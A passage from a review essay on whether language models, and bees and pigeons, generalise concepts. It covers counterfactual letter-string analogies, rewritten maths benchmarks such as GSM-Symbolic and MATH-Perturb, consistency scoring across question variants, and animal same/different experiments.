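| Two | 31.7% | 19.4% | 13.1% | 21.9% |
| Three | 26.0% | 16.0% | 7.8% | 19.5% |

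On the simplest puzzles, people did about equally well in every alphabet, while the models did worse when the letters were rearranged and much worse with symbols. On puzzles with one generalisation, people also did much worse with symbols. On puzzles with three generalisations, both people and models scored low in every alphabet. Those scores could not fall much further, so their steadiness is not evidence of a robust ability. The near tie between people and GPT-3 in the second row is also misleading, because GPT-3's figure leaves out the symbol alphabets and the human figure includes them.

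The smallest changes to the alphabet are a weak test. If only b and u trade places, a solver who uses the ordinary alphabet will still correctly change i j k l to i j k m, so the puzzle doesn't detect this shortcut. Rearranging 20 letters makes the shortcut fail much more often.

Lewis and Mitchell also sorted a sample of wrong answers to the simplest puzzles. About 39% of the human errors followed a different but valid rule, compared with 22% of GPT-4's and 6% of GPT-3's. If these answers counted as correct, people would score roughly 85% and GPT-4 57%. These estimates are rough because the sample did not reflect how often each kind of puzzle produced errors, but the scoring clearly does not explain the whole gap. GPT-3 and GPT-4 also sometimes used the ordinary alphabet instead of the one in the instructions, which suggests that they relied on familiar material. Very few people made this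 error.

### Moving the blank and reordering the answers

The study also included variants of the digit matrices and stories. A simple digit matrix has the rows 2 3 4, 3 4 5 and 4 5 blank, and the solver has to fill in the 6. Lewis and Mitchell moved the blank to a random cell in one matrix variant and replaced the digits with symbols in the other.

| Digit matrices | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
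| Original | 71.5% | 81.3% | 81.0% |
| Blank in a random cell | 77.1% | 48.0% | 47.7% |
| Symbols instead of digits | 70.4% | 79.0% | 79.2% |

Replacing digits with symbols barely changed the models' accuracy, even though unfamiliar symbols had hurt it badly on letter strings. The symbol version leaves out puzzles in which the digits rise or fall, because the symbols had no order. The models could therefore cope with new symbols when they only had to track which ones were the same. Moving the blank lowered GPT-4's accuracy by 33 points, though GPT-4 had correctly located the blank in all nine trials of a comprehension check. A language model can fill a blank in the last cell by continuing the text, but for a blank elsewhere it must also use the cells that follow, which may explain the drop.

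In the story problems, the solver reads one story and chooses which of two others is more analogous to it. In one problem, the first story is about a mule that suspects some pears are rotten and wants to check, but cannot reach them. In the analogous story, a girl suspects that some records are bad and wants to buy them to find out, but cannot afford them. The other story has similar events with different causes, because the girl wants the records, finds them too expensive, and then decides that they are probably boring.

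GPT-4 chose correctly for all 18 stories when the right answer came first and for 13 when it came second. Lewis and Mitchell found the same bias in Webb and colleagues' data (16 and 11). People scored 78% in either order. When Lewis and Mitchell reworded the right answers so that they no longer matched the first story sentence by sentence, GPT-4 fell from 86% to 72% and people fell from 78% to 70%. With only 18 stories, the difference between those two drops could easily be due to chance.

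### The counting explanation

Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied that the scrambled alphabet tested counting as well as analogy. To see that m comes two places after v, they argued, the solver has to find the positions of both letters in a list, and language models are bad at counting. They published the reply as a preprint (2024) and then in a journal as *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2025).

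They tested this explanation by giving GPT-4 a tool for writing and running programs. Their prompt did not tell it to use the tool or pay attention to positions. For the puzzle about q a h v, GPT-4 wrote a program that looked up each letter's place in the alphabet. It found that the last letter had moved two places forward and moved f two places forward too.

GPT-4 solved 21.7% of the puzzles without a tool for running code, but did about as well as people when it had one. In a control experiment, Webb and colleagues told the version with the tool not to use it, and accuracy was 22.5%, so the improvement came from running code and not from another difference between the two versions. GPT-4 also did better when asked to reason in words before answering, but still much worse than people. Webb and colleagues also asked it how far apart two letters were in the scrambled alphabet, using intervals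 from two places back to two places forward. It was right 10.8% of the time, which is worse than guessing within that range.

Accuracy varied widely between the transformations. Webb and colleagues report in the preprint that GPT-4 with code solved 70 of 120 puzzles (58%), including 19 of the 20 successor puzzles but none of the 20 that required fixing a sequence. In 16 of those 20, however, its answer followed another valid rule. At the larger interval, it also failed nine of the ten puzzles that required extending a sequence. In those nine, it did not use code to measure the interval and wrongly assumed that it was one. It used code on the tenth puzzle and solved it. This is some of the best evidence for the counting explanation, although it comes from only ten puzzles.

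Lewis and Mitchell object that solving such a puzzle only requires understanding what "next" and "previous" mean in the scrambled alphabet, not knowing that b is its sixth letter. They also point out that arithmetic on letter positions goes against the purpose of these puzzles, which Hofstadter and Mitchell meant to be free of arithmetic.

A related objection is that the program turns an unfamiliar puzzle into a familiar one about numbers. Wu and colleagues had already warned that a model may pass some counterfactual tasks by translating them back to the default conditions. Webb and colleagues answer that people also solve new problems by relating them to ones they know, and that GPT-4 found the translation itself. This reply is fair, because the positions come from the order of the new alphabet, so using them to find a letter's successor still uses the concept. But the result is for GPT-4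 with a tool, and does not show how well GPT-4 could use the concept when it had to answer directly.

### Whether the next-letter check had already answered this

Lewis and Mitchell checked whether the models understood the new alphabets by asking which letter came before or after a given one. The table shows the results for letter pairs in which at least one letter had moved, and for symbols.

| Model | Next letter | Previous letter | Next symbol | Previous symbol |
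|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 82% | not tested | 100% | not tested |
| GPT-3.5 | 95% | 75% | 94% | 94% |
| GPT-4 | 100% | 97% | 100% | 100% |

GPT-3.5's average score for identifying the previous letter hides a very low score in one condition. *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning* (Lewis and Mitchell, 2024), an earlier version of the study, reports that GPT-3.5 was right only 49% of the time when two letters had moved. A poor grasp of the alphabet may still explain some of that model's failures.

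GPT-4's results undermine the claim that the puzzles require counting. GPT-4 could find a letter's neighbours in a new alphabet almost without error, and Lewis and Mitchell's simplest puzzles involve steps of only one place. The models also did worst with symbols, even though counting through ten symbols should be easier than counting through 26 letters. That comparison rests on 40 puzzles, and Webb and colleagues did not try using code on the symbol puzzles.

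The check was inconclusive because it tested only one of the puzzle's two steps. The solver has to recognise the relation between two given letters and then apply it to a third. Lewis and Mitchell tested the second step, while the 10.8% result concerns the first. The two results do not contradict each other, because they come from different versions of GPT-4, different alphabets and different questions. A better check would show the model v and g and ask whether g comes immediately after v. For Hodel and West's puzzles, which use steps of two places, a check of immediate neighbours is also too easy.

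In *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?*, Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2024) gave 62 adults, 42 children aged seven to nine, and four models five simple puzzles in each of three alphabets. The puzzles included steps of two. The third alphabet was a list of keyboard symbols.

| Solver | Latin | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88% | 91% | 89% |
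| Children | 62% | 66% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 63% | 48% |
| Claude 3.5 | 68% | 62% | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79% | 74% | 27% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60% | 39% | 14% |

The children were less accurate than three of the models in at least one alphabet, but their accuracy did not fall as the alphabets became less familiar. In a separate check, Stevenson and colleagues asked the models for the letter one or two places before or after a given letter. All four models did worse at two places than at one, which could explain why they had trouble with puzzles that use a two-place step.

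The counting explanation cannot explain all the drops. Claude 3.5 did about equally well on the check in all three alphabets, but its puzzle score fell by 22 points. GPT-4o did well on the check in both Latin and Greek letters, but its puzzle score fell by 22 points from Latin to Greek. Llama's results fit the counting explanation better, since Llama had trouble with symbols in both the check and the puzzles.

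These models had to answer in at most ten tokens (words or parts of words). A model that can find a neighbouring letter when asked may still fail to do so as one step in a longer problem if it has no room to write the steps down. The check is therefore stronger evidence that the models know the alphabet than that they can combine steps. Control items, discussed in a later section, can test that ability separately.

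### The same alphabet in 2026

Later models do far better. *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models* (Long, Xu and Parhi, 2026) tested five of them on Hodel and West's scrambled alphabet, with 600 puzzles at each interval. GPT-5.4 ran at its high reasoning setting and the others at their providers' default settings.

| Model | Interval of one | Interval of two |
|---|---|---|
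| GPT-5.4 | 99.17% | 97.33% |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.50% | 85.33% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.67% | 76.00% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.33% | 62.67% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.67% | 29.50% |

At the larger interval, four of the models scored above the 51.5% that people averaged in Webb and colleagues' experiment, and GLM-5.3 scored well below it. Long and colleagues did not test people, and people given an example in the new alphabet may score higher than 51.5%.

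Longer reasoning helped GPT-5.4, which scored 89.33% at its low setting and 99.17% at its high one on the smaller interval. But GLM-5.3 was the least accurate model even though it took more than five times as long per puzzle as GPT-5.4 at its high setting, so time spent does not reliably predict accuracy across models.

Much of the remaining difficulty lies in one transformation, fixing a sequence. On these puzzles, with the larger interval, Kimi-K3 scored 48%, GLM-5.3 7% and Qwen3.8-27B 3%. Without them, Qwen's average at that interval would be about 75%. Long and colleagues accepted only one answer per puzzle, and GPT-4 with code had often followed another valid rule on this transformation. Some of the low scores may therefore come from models doing the same. However, GPT-5.4 scored 98% on the same transformation at the smaller interval, so a model can infer the intended rule.

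All of these results come from a single scrambled alphabet, which has been public since 2023 along with its puzzles and the code that generates them. In 2024, Webb and colleagues tested GPT-4 on a second scrambled alphabet and found nearly the same accuracy, so memorisation is unlikely to explain that model's results. Long and colleagues did not test a second alphabet. Some models scored low even though the puzzles were online, and GPT-5.4's gain from extra reasoning suggests that it worked the answers out. Still, a new alphabet takes seconds to generate and would be a much stronger test of whether 99% accuracy extends to any order of letters.

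### What followed from GPT-3's failure

Webb and colleagues had inferred a very general ability from GPT-3's performance on puzzles in the ordinary alphabet. If the ability were that general, GPT-3 should also have solved the puzzles in an unfamiliar alphabet, and it mostly could not. This is enough to reject the claim of generality for GPT-3 as tested, whatever caused the failure. Even if GPT-3 failed because it had trouble counting, it still could not apply the rule to new material without help.

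GPT-3's failure on the longer problems was much weaker evidence that it lacked the concept of a successor, because it correctly named the next letter in most of the cases where letters had moved and in every case with symbols. It had some grasp of the concept but failed to use it within a longer problem, much as other models could define a haiku and then misjudge whether a poem was one.

The failure also does not support a conclusion about language models in general, because GPT-4 overcame much of it with a tool and GPT-5.4 has since come close to a perfect score on the same alphabet. These later successes do not show that GPT-3 had the ability all along, since GPT-5.4 is a different model and could reason before answering. A result on a variant applies only to the model and conditions tested, so a tester has to run the variant again when either changes.

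## Rewritten mathematics and language questions

Letter-string puzzles are easy to vary because a program generates them. Researchers can also vary questions written in ordinary language by turning them into templates. Suppose a phone booth charges $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, and the question is what a 60-minute call costs. The answer is 10 × 0.60 + 50 × 0.50 = $31. To make a template, the researcher replaces the numbers with variables and writes a formula for the answer:

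- the price is a dollars a minute for the first m minutes and b dollars a minute after that;
- the call lasts n minutes, where n is greater than m;
- the answer is a·m + b·(n − m).

A program can now draw new values, such as a = 0.80, m = 20, b = 0.40 and n = 45, and compute the new answer, $26. It can also replace the phone booth with a hotel phone. All these questions are variants, because the rule stays the same.

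### GSM-Symbolic

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, made 100 such templates from GSM8K, a popular set of school arithmetic questions that they suspected had leaked into training data. They generated 50 questions from each template and tested 25 models on these questions and on three altered versions. The first version added one clause that changes the answer, and the second added two. In the phone question, one clause might lower the price again to $0.30 after 25 minutes, and another might give a 25% discount on a bill over $10. The third version added a clause that looks relevant but doesn't affect the answer.

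| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | One added clause | Two added clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 63.4% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma2-27B | 92.0% | 88.3% | 80.7% | 63.4% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 93.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 94.3% | 89.1% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 95.4% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

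Changing only the names affected scores less than changing the numbers did. Adding clauses greatly lowered the small models' scores, but a longer question gives a model more chances to make a mistake, so this drop is weak evidence about whether a model has the concepts involved.

The irrelevant clauses attracted the most attention. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but Llama 3 8B and o1-mini both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesised that language models imitate solution steps from their training data rather than reason logically.

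### How much of the drop is real

The comparison between old and new numbers depends on only 100 original questions. A score of 88% on 100 questions has a margin of error of about six points either way, and Phi-3.5-mini's score fell by just under six points, from 88.0% to 82.1%. Mirzadeh and colleagues used a test that treats the original score as exact. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, objected that both scores are uncertain. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that the drops they reported are not statistically significant if both scores are treated as uncertain. They reply that someone who understands a question should answer it correctly whatever the names are, so any variation between versions matters. This is a good argument for scoring each question by its variants, but it doesn't support a claim about average accuracy.

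Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the models with a method that allows for some templates being harder than others. They also noticed that the new questions contain larger numbers than the originals. To measure this, they added up the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in each question:

γ = Σ log₁₀(n).

A question that contains 10 and 60 has γ = 1 + 1.78 = 2.78, and one that contains 100 and 600 has γ = 4.78. They then modelled the odds of a right answer as

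log(odds) = β₀ + β₁·(1 if the question is a variant) + β₂·γ + (difficulty of the template).

If β₁ stays negative when the equation includes γ, larger numbers do not fully explain the drop. Without γ, only eight of the 20 models changed significantly, and adding it removed the significance for four of them. For five of the eight, the effect was no longer significant with any of four other prompt formats.

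A drop that isn't significant may still be real, since 100 original questions are too few to detect a small one. Eight of the 20 tests gave significant results, whereas chance alone would produce one on average. Mirzadeh and colleagues had also checked the arithmetic, and found that Gemma2-9B got 98.9% of its individual calculations right on the original questions and 98.3% on the variants. If a question takes four calculations, that difference would lower accuracy by about two points, but Gemma2-9B's accuracy fell by eight. Arithmetic errors therefore seem to explain less than half of the drop, although larger numbers could also make it harder to set up the right calculation.

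The much larger drops from irrelevant clauses have a different weakness, which is that some of the clauses may not have been irrelevant. Mirzadeh and colleagues did not release those questions, so *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a LessWrong post, used Claude Opus 4.6 to write new ones. Accuracy on these fell about as much for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 as it had in the original study. GPT-5.5 then judged which of the 945 added clauses were irrelevant, and kept only 117. One rejected clause mentioned that some bags had held a different weight last season, which a reader could take as a correction. On the 117 remaining questions, accuracy fell by zero to two points, which is indistinguishable from no drop.

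The 2024 study also tested GPT-4o, and the post used a snapshot from that period. GPT-4o's drop disappeared too, so newer models cannot be the whole explanation. Many of the clauses were probably ambiguous. But the filter may have removed too much, because a language model that tends to subtract small kiwis might also classify the clause about them as ambiguous. When Claude filtered the clauses, it disagreed with GPT-5.5 about many of them, and one of the two kept 36% instead of 12%, though the drops remained indistinguishable from zero. Nobody gave the questions to people, who could have settled which clauses mislead a careful reader.

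The post treats GSM-Symbolic as saturated, meaning that current models score too close to the maximum for the benchmark to show differences. GPT-4o had already reached 94.9% in 2024.

### Changes that break the old method

A model can pass every variant in GSM-Symbolic by learning one method per template. In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested whether models keep using a familiar method when it no longer works. They took 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a collection of American school competition problems, and had twelve mathematically trained doctoral students write two new versions of each. One version makes a "simple" change that leaves the original method valid, and the other makes a "hard" change that alters the wording just as little but causes that method to fail. Both changes give the problem a new answer, so a model cannot succeed by repeating the old one.

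In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table and three of them, chosen at random, give a presentation. What is the probability that the three were sitting next to each other? There are 120 ways to choose three people and ten ways to choose three neighbours, so the answer is 10/120 = 1/12. Seating twelve people at the table instead would be a simple change, because the same method would give the answer, 12/220 = 3/55.

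In the hard version, three of the ten people present in a particular order. The first presenter must have sat next to the second, and the second next to the third. The three must still be neighbours, but the one in the middle must also present second. That happens a third of the time, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reduced the new condition to the old one and answered 1/12. Over 20 attempts, it was right half the time, and 30% of its mistakes were of this kind.

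| Model | Original | Simple change | Hard change |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| o1-preview | 87.8% | 87.8% | 72.4% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6% | 31.5% | 10.0% |

The hard versions were also meant to require more advanced skills, so a failure in the last column could come from either a harder problem or a misapplied method. To separate these causes, Huang and colleagues read 20 errors from each of two models, all on hard versions of problems the model had solved in an easier version. They attributed about 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude's to memorised methods or assumptions. These shares are rough because they come from only eight and five errors, but they suggest that most of the drop came from the added difficulty.

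An experiment with worked examples provides further evidence that the models misapply methods. When Huang and colleagues first showed the models the original problem and its solution, nearly all the models did better on the simple versions. On the hard versions, the large proprietary models corrected 24% to 40% of their earlier errors, but they also began to fail problems they had solved without the example. For most models, the net gain was under five points.

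The simple variants were good at exposing memorised answers. MATH has a public training part and a test part, and Huang and colleagues used problems from both. MetaMath-13B, a small mathematics model, solved 32.3% of the original problems from the training part but only 7.3% of their simple variants. On problems from the test part, it solved 5.2% of the originals and 7.8% of the variants. The variants were therefore not much harder in general, and most of the model's success on the training problems depended on having seen them. Few of the other models showed such an extreme drop.

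All these models date from early 2025 or before, so their scores are weak evidence about current models. But a later test, using riddles with one altered detail, found that models still make this mistake.

### Three kinds of generalisation in OMEGA

MATH-Perturb could not control what the models had learned before the test. Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *OMEGA*, trained models on generated problems themselves, using 40 templates from arithmetic, algebra, combinatorics, number theory, geometry and logic. They distinguished three kinds of generalisation:

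- **Exploratory:** the model uses a known method on a larger case. It practises counting rectangles in an octagon and then has to count them in a twelve-sided figure.
- **Compositional:** the model combines two skills that it practised separately. It learns to find the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers and to find the roots of a polynomial, and then has to find the greatest common divisor of two polynomials.
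- **Transformative:** the model has to give up a practised method for a different one.

In one transformative problem, the task is to count the words of length n that can be formed from three letters when each letter is available n − 1 times. In training, the model solved similar problems by listing cases according to how often a letter occurs. Here it is much quicker to count all 3ⁿ words and subtract the three that use one letter n times, which gives 3ⁿ − 3.

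Sun and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which rewards right answers, to train the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 problems per experiment. Training often helped with exploratory problems. On logic puzzles, accuracy rose by 61 points at the levels of complexity used in training and by 53 points at a higher level. In geometry, the gains were 31 and 8 points.

The gains on compositional problems were smaller. For one pair of skills, accuracy on rotated polygons rose by nearly 70 points from 13%, and accuracy on letter patterns rose from 6% to 22%. But accuracy on most problems that combined two practised skills rose by only a few points, and accuracy on the greatest-common-divisor problems with polynomials did not rise. On transformative problems, accuracy mostly stayed near zero. The untrained model solved about 70% of the transformative problems about the rank of a matrix,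 but training lowered this by 30 points while raising accuracy on the practised kind by 56.

Exploratory problems are variant tests (level 1) with values outside the training range, like the extrapolation split of the matrix puzzles. Transformative problems are closest to concept-level tests (level 2), since they keep the material and change the rule, but they also test whether the solver can resist a method that has just earned rewards. Most compositional problems are concept-level tests that need two concepts at once, but finding a common divisor of polynomials arguably tests an old concept in a new domain (level 3). The polynomials x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4 share the factor x² + 1 in the same sense that 12 and 18 share the factor 6. All of OMEGA's tests are within mathematics.

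The three kinds of problem also differ in difficulty, which Sun and colleagues did not control for. If the transformative problems are too hard for a model with seven billion parameters, it would score near zero whatever it had learned. The matrix result is more informative because the untrained model could solve those problems.

### Scoring by the share of variants answered correctly

In some language questions, a researcher can replace a word without changing the answer. *MERGE* (Zgreabăn, Deoskar and Abzianidze, 2025) uses pairs of sentences for which the solver must decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. For example, "a girl is feeding a horse" implies "a girl is feeding an animal", and the implication still holds when "boy" replaces "girl" in both sentences.

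They used language models to generate replacements for nouns, verbs and adjectives that occur in both sentences. To keep the new sentences from being strange, a replacement had to belong to the same word class as the original word and be at least as probable in its context. They kept only originals with at least 20 variants. They checked 100 variants from each of three datasets by hand and accepted 91, 98 and 100.

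Average accuracy hides whether a model's errors are concentrated in a few originals or spread over many. Zgreabăn and colleagues therefore counted an original as solved only if the model classified at least a share t of its variants correctly. With N originals, if the model gets cᵢ of the mᵢ variants of original i right, the score is

S(t) = (number of originals with cᵢ/mᵢ ≥ t) / N.

Suppose two models are each tested on ten original questions with ten variants apiece. Model A gets every variant right for eight of the originals and every variant wrong for the other two. Model B gets eight of the ten variants right for every original.

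| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Score at t = 50% | 80% | 100% |
| Score at t = 80% | 80% | 100% |
| Score at t = 90% | 80% | 0% |

Model A either can or cannot handle a given pair of sentences, regardless of the words used, while Model B is affected by the words every time. At t = 100%, this measure is the same as the strict score on grid puzzles.

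Zgreabăn and colleagues tested models trained for this task along with two general language models, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Average accuracy on the variants was close to accuracy on the originals. They then looked for the threshold at which S(t) equals accuracy on the originals. This threshold would be 100% for a perfectly consistent model, but it was around 50% for most models and 58% at best. They conclude that the models generalise poorly.

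The 50% figure is weaker evidence than it seems. As t rises from 0 to 100%, S(t) never increases, and its average over all thresholds equals the average accuracy on the variants (if each original counts equally). Since that average was close to the accuracy on the originals, the curve of any model that is not perfectly consistent must start above that level and end below it. The curve will often cross that level near the middle, even if the inconsistency is tiny.

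A model might get every variant right for 88 of 100 original questions and none right for eight. For the other four, it might get 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the variants right, respectively. Its average accuracy on the variants would then be 90%. If it also scored 90% on the originals, the curve would match that score at thresholds between 40% and 60%, yet the model would still score 88% when every variant must be right.

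The size of the fall at high thresholds is therefore more useful than the crossing point. In Zgreabăn and colleagues' results, the fall became statistically significant at a threshold of 60% and was especially steep for the two general models. However, when models classified an original correctly, they also classified 97% of its variants correctly. The exceptions still matter when a threshold requires every variant to be correct. Models generally had more difficulty with replaced verbs than with replaced nouns, and the least difficulty with replaced adjectives.

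### Humanity's First Exam

The models in MERGE were small. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar but stricter standard to 18 recent models, including the leading ones from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The exam has 544 questions meant to be easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with one original and three variants that change names, wording or layout but keep the logic.

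Each model answered every question six times. If c of the six answers were right, the chance that four drawn at random from the six are all right is C(c, 4)/C(6, 4), where C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four items from n. Kelly and colleagues multiplied the chances for the four questions in a family to get the family score, which is the probability that 16 answers, four to each question, are all correct. A model that answers three questions correctly all six times and the fourth five times has an accuracy of 23/24, or 96%, but a family score of 5/15, or 33%.

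| Model | One try | All 16 answers right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

The five best models scored 96% to 98% on one try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right every time. GPT-6.2 Astra got all 16 answers right 92.4% of the time, while a model with an independent 97.8% chance on each answer would do so only 70% of the time. Astra's errors are concentrated in a few questions that it nearly always gets wrong. Averaged over all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model never answered correctly and half from questions it answered correctly only some of the time.

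If a model lacked the ability that a family tests, it should fail several of the family's four questions. But among the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the families with any error had errors on just one question. Different models also tended to fail the same question. In one spatial family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, while the other three questions caused hardly any errors. That variant was probably harder in some way the reviewers missed, so a variant can keep a question's logic and still change its difficulty. A later section covers ways to estimate the difficulty of single items.

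Kelly and colleagues used Claude Fable 5.2 to classify the wrong answers, and it attributed 73% of them to errors of visual perception. In another 8%, the tested model had answered a familiar version of the question, for example by giving the textbook solution to a riddle whose key condition had been changed. This is the same mistake as answering 1/12 to the new question about the round table. The best models were very consistent on text. GPT-6.2 Astra's family score on mathematical and rule-following questions was 98.3%.

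The exam does not show that models are less reliable than people. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in their trial panel had failed, so the scores are probably lower than they would be on ordinary easy questions. Four people tried each original once and were right 90.8% of the time, less often than the best models. They did not try the variants or repeat any questions. A person with an independent 90.8% chance of answering each of the four questions in a family correctly would get all four right 68% of the time, even without repeats.

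### Outside the template

Variants reveal memorised answers, as they did for MetaMath-13B, and show how often a model fails at something it can usually do. However, they cannot detect a solver that has only learned the formula behind a template. In the phone question, a program that puts the four numbers into a·m + b·(n − m) will answer every variant correctly without representing what a price per minute is. Scoring all 50 variants together instead of averaging them does not help, because the program gets them all right.

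To find out whether a solver can use the concept, a tester has to ask a question that the solver cannot answer just by applying the formula. With the original prices, the tester could ask how long a call lasted if it cost $31, or which calls would be cheaper at a flat price of $0.55 a minute (those under 20 minutes). Both questions keep the same material and require the idea of a rate. For a cross-domain test, the tester could show a graph of the water level in a straight-sided tank, rising steeply at first and then more gently, and ask when someone turned down the tap.

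The scores of o1-mini on MATH-Perturb show how much can depend on this choice. It solved 94.3% of the original problems, 95.0% of the simple variants and 78.5% of the hard variants. A tester who had only the first two sets would have found no drop in performance.

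## Same and different in bees, pigeons and neural networks

A question about a water tank is a cross-domain test of "rate" only if the solver has not already practised on water tanks. Outsiders can rarely check this for a large language model. Researchers who work with animals and small neural networks know much more about the learner's training, and they have studied the concept "same" for decades.

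### Honeybees in a Y-shaped maze

*Learning of sameness/difference relationships by honey bees* (Giurfa, 2021) describes an experiment that Giurfa and his colleagues published in 2001. A bee flew into a Y-shaped maze to collect sugar solution. At the entrance it passed a sample, either a yellow disc or a blue one. It then chose between two arms, one marked with a yellow disc and the other with a blue one. The sugar was in the arm whose disc matched the sample. The sample's color varied and the matching disc switched sides at random, so a bee that always flew to yellow or always turned left would find sugar only half the time. Psychologists call this procedure delayed matching to sample, because the bee can no longer see the sample when it chooses.

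After 60 training trials, the researchers replaced the discs with two black-and-white gratings, one vertical and one horizontal. Bees trained only on colours chose the grating that matched the sample. Bees trained on gratings matched colours, as did bees trained on odours. *Abstract concept learning in a simple neural network* (Cope, Vasilaki and colleagues, 2018) puts the average at about 75% correct, compared with 50% for guessing, both in these transfer tests and in tests with the training stimuli. The bees received no sugar in the transfer tests, so they could not have learned the right answers there.

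The transfer tests matter because a bee could master the training without any grasp of sameness. Two colours allow only four combinations of sample and arm, so a bee could memorise the two that lead to sugar, yellow after yellow and blue after blue. Those memories would not help it choose between gratings.

The bees did about as well with new stimuli as with familiar ones. *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?*, a review of such experiments, calls their transfer perfect, which is true only in that sense. The review also notes that nobody had shown transfer between senses even in non-human primates.

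However, what the bees had learned before the experiment was not fully known. They were older bees that had foraged outdoors, and Giurfa accepts that they may have drawn on something they learned there. Their choices were random at the start of training, so they did not arrive with a habit of matching. The experiment is therefore good evidence that bees can apply sameness to new material, but weaker evidence that 60 trials were enough to teach it to them.

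### What the bees may have been doing

Some critics attribute the result to flower constancy, a foraging bee's tendency to keep visiting the same kind of flower. Giurfa replies that this habit depends on finding food at the flower, whereas the sample in the maze never offered any. Flower constancy also cannot explain why other bees learned to choose the stimulus that differed from the sample, and transferred that rule too.

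Cope and colleagues offer a simpler mechanism. Certain cells in the bee's brain respond up to 50% less strongly when a stimulus is repeated, and the effect lasts for several minutes. In a simulated network based on the bee's brain, they added neurons that fire only when those cells respond strongly, which happens when a stimulus is new. The network learns to avoid the arm that triggers these neurons if matching earns the reward, and to approach it if non-matching does. The simulated bees learned about as fast as real ones and transferred both rules to new stimuli.

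This shows that a learner can pass a transfer test with the rule "avoid whatever is new", though it does not show that real bees work this way. Unlike the memorised colour combinations, this rule works for any stimulus the brain can register. But it applies more narrowly than sameness, because it works only when one stimulus comes shortly before the other.

Another experiment in Giurfa's review is harder to explain by novelty. Bees saw a sample of two or three items and had to choose the display with the same number. They succeeded even when the items differed from the sample in colour, shape and arrangement, although they sometimes failed with four items. In these tests both displays in the maze looked new, and the correct one matched the sample only in number. The novelty mechanism could still work if the bee's brain had cells that respond to a particular number of items and adapt to it,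 but Cope and colleagues' model has no such cells.

### How many pictures a pigeon needs

Pigeons were long thought unable to learn the concept "same". In *Issues in the Comparative Cognition of Abstract-Concept Learning* (2007), Katz, Wright and Bodily trace this belief partly to experiments that used too few training pictures. In their own work, a pigeon or monkey saw two pictures, one above the other, and a white rectangle. The animal earned a reward by pecking or touching the lower picture if the two pictures were the same, or the rectangle if they differed.

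Training began with eight pictures. Once an animal had learned to respond correctly, the researchers tested it on new pictures, each shown only once. They then enlarged the training set to 16, 32, 64 and 128 pictures, and for pigeons to 256, 512 and 1,024, testing the animals again along the way. After training on eight pictures, neither pigeons nor monkeys transferred what they had learned to new ones. Transfer improved as the set grew, until the animals did as well on new pictures as on familiar ones. Rhesus and capuchin monkeys reached this point at 128 pictures and pigeons at 256.

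The extra practice that came with larger sets does not explain the improvement. Pigeons that trained for just as long on the original eight pictures showed no transfer, and the one monkey trained this way showed some transfer in two of the tests but later fell back to chance. Resemblance between new and old pictures cannot explain the improvement either, since people's ratings of the pictures' similarity had little or no correlation with how well the animals transferred.

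Larger sets may help partly because they make memorising impractical. A set of n pictures gives n identical pairs and n(n − 1) different ones, or n² in total. An animal that memorises pairs has to learn 64 of them for eight pictures, but up to 16,384 for 128 pictures and 65,536 for 256. The rule "peck the lower picture if the two match" is equally simple for any number of pictures.

Katz and colleagues count transfer as complete only when accuracy on new items equals accuracy on familiar ones, because partial transfer can be explained with or without the concept. In their example, an animal scores 90% on familiar pictures and 70% on new ones. It may apply the concept to half of the new pairs and guess on the rest, which would give 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 50% = 70%. Or it may never use the concept, and respond to each new picture as it would to the most similar training picture.

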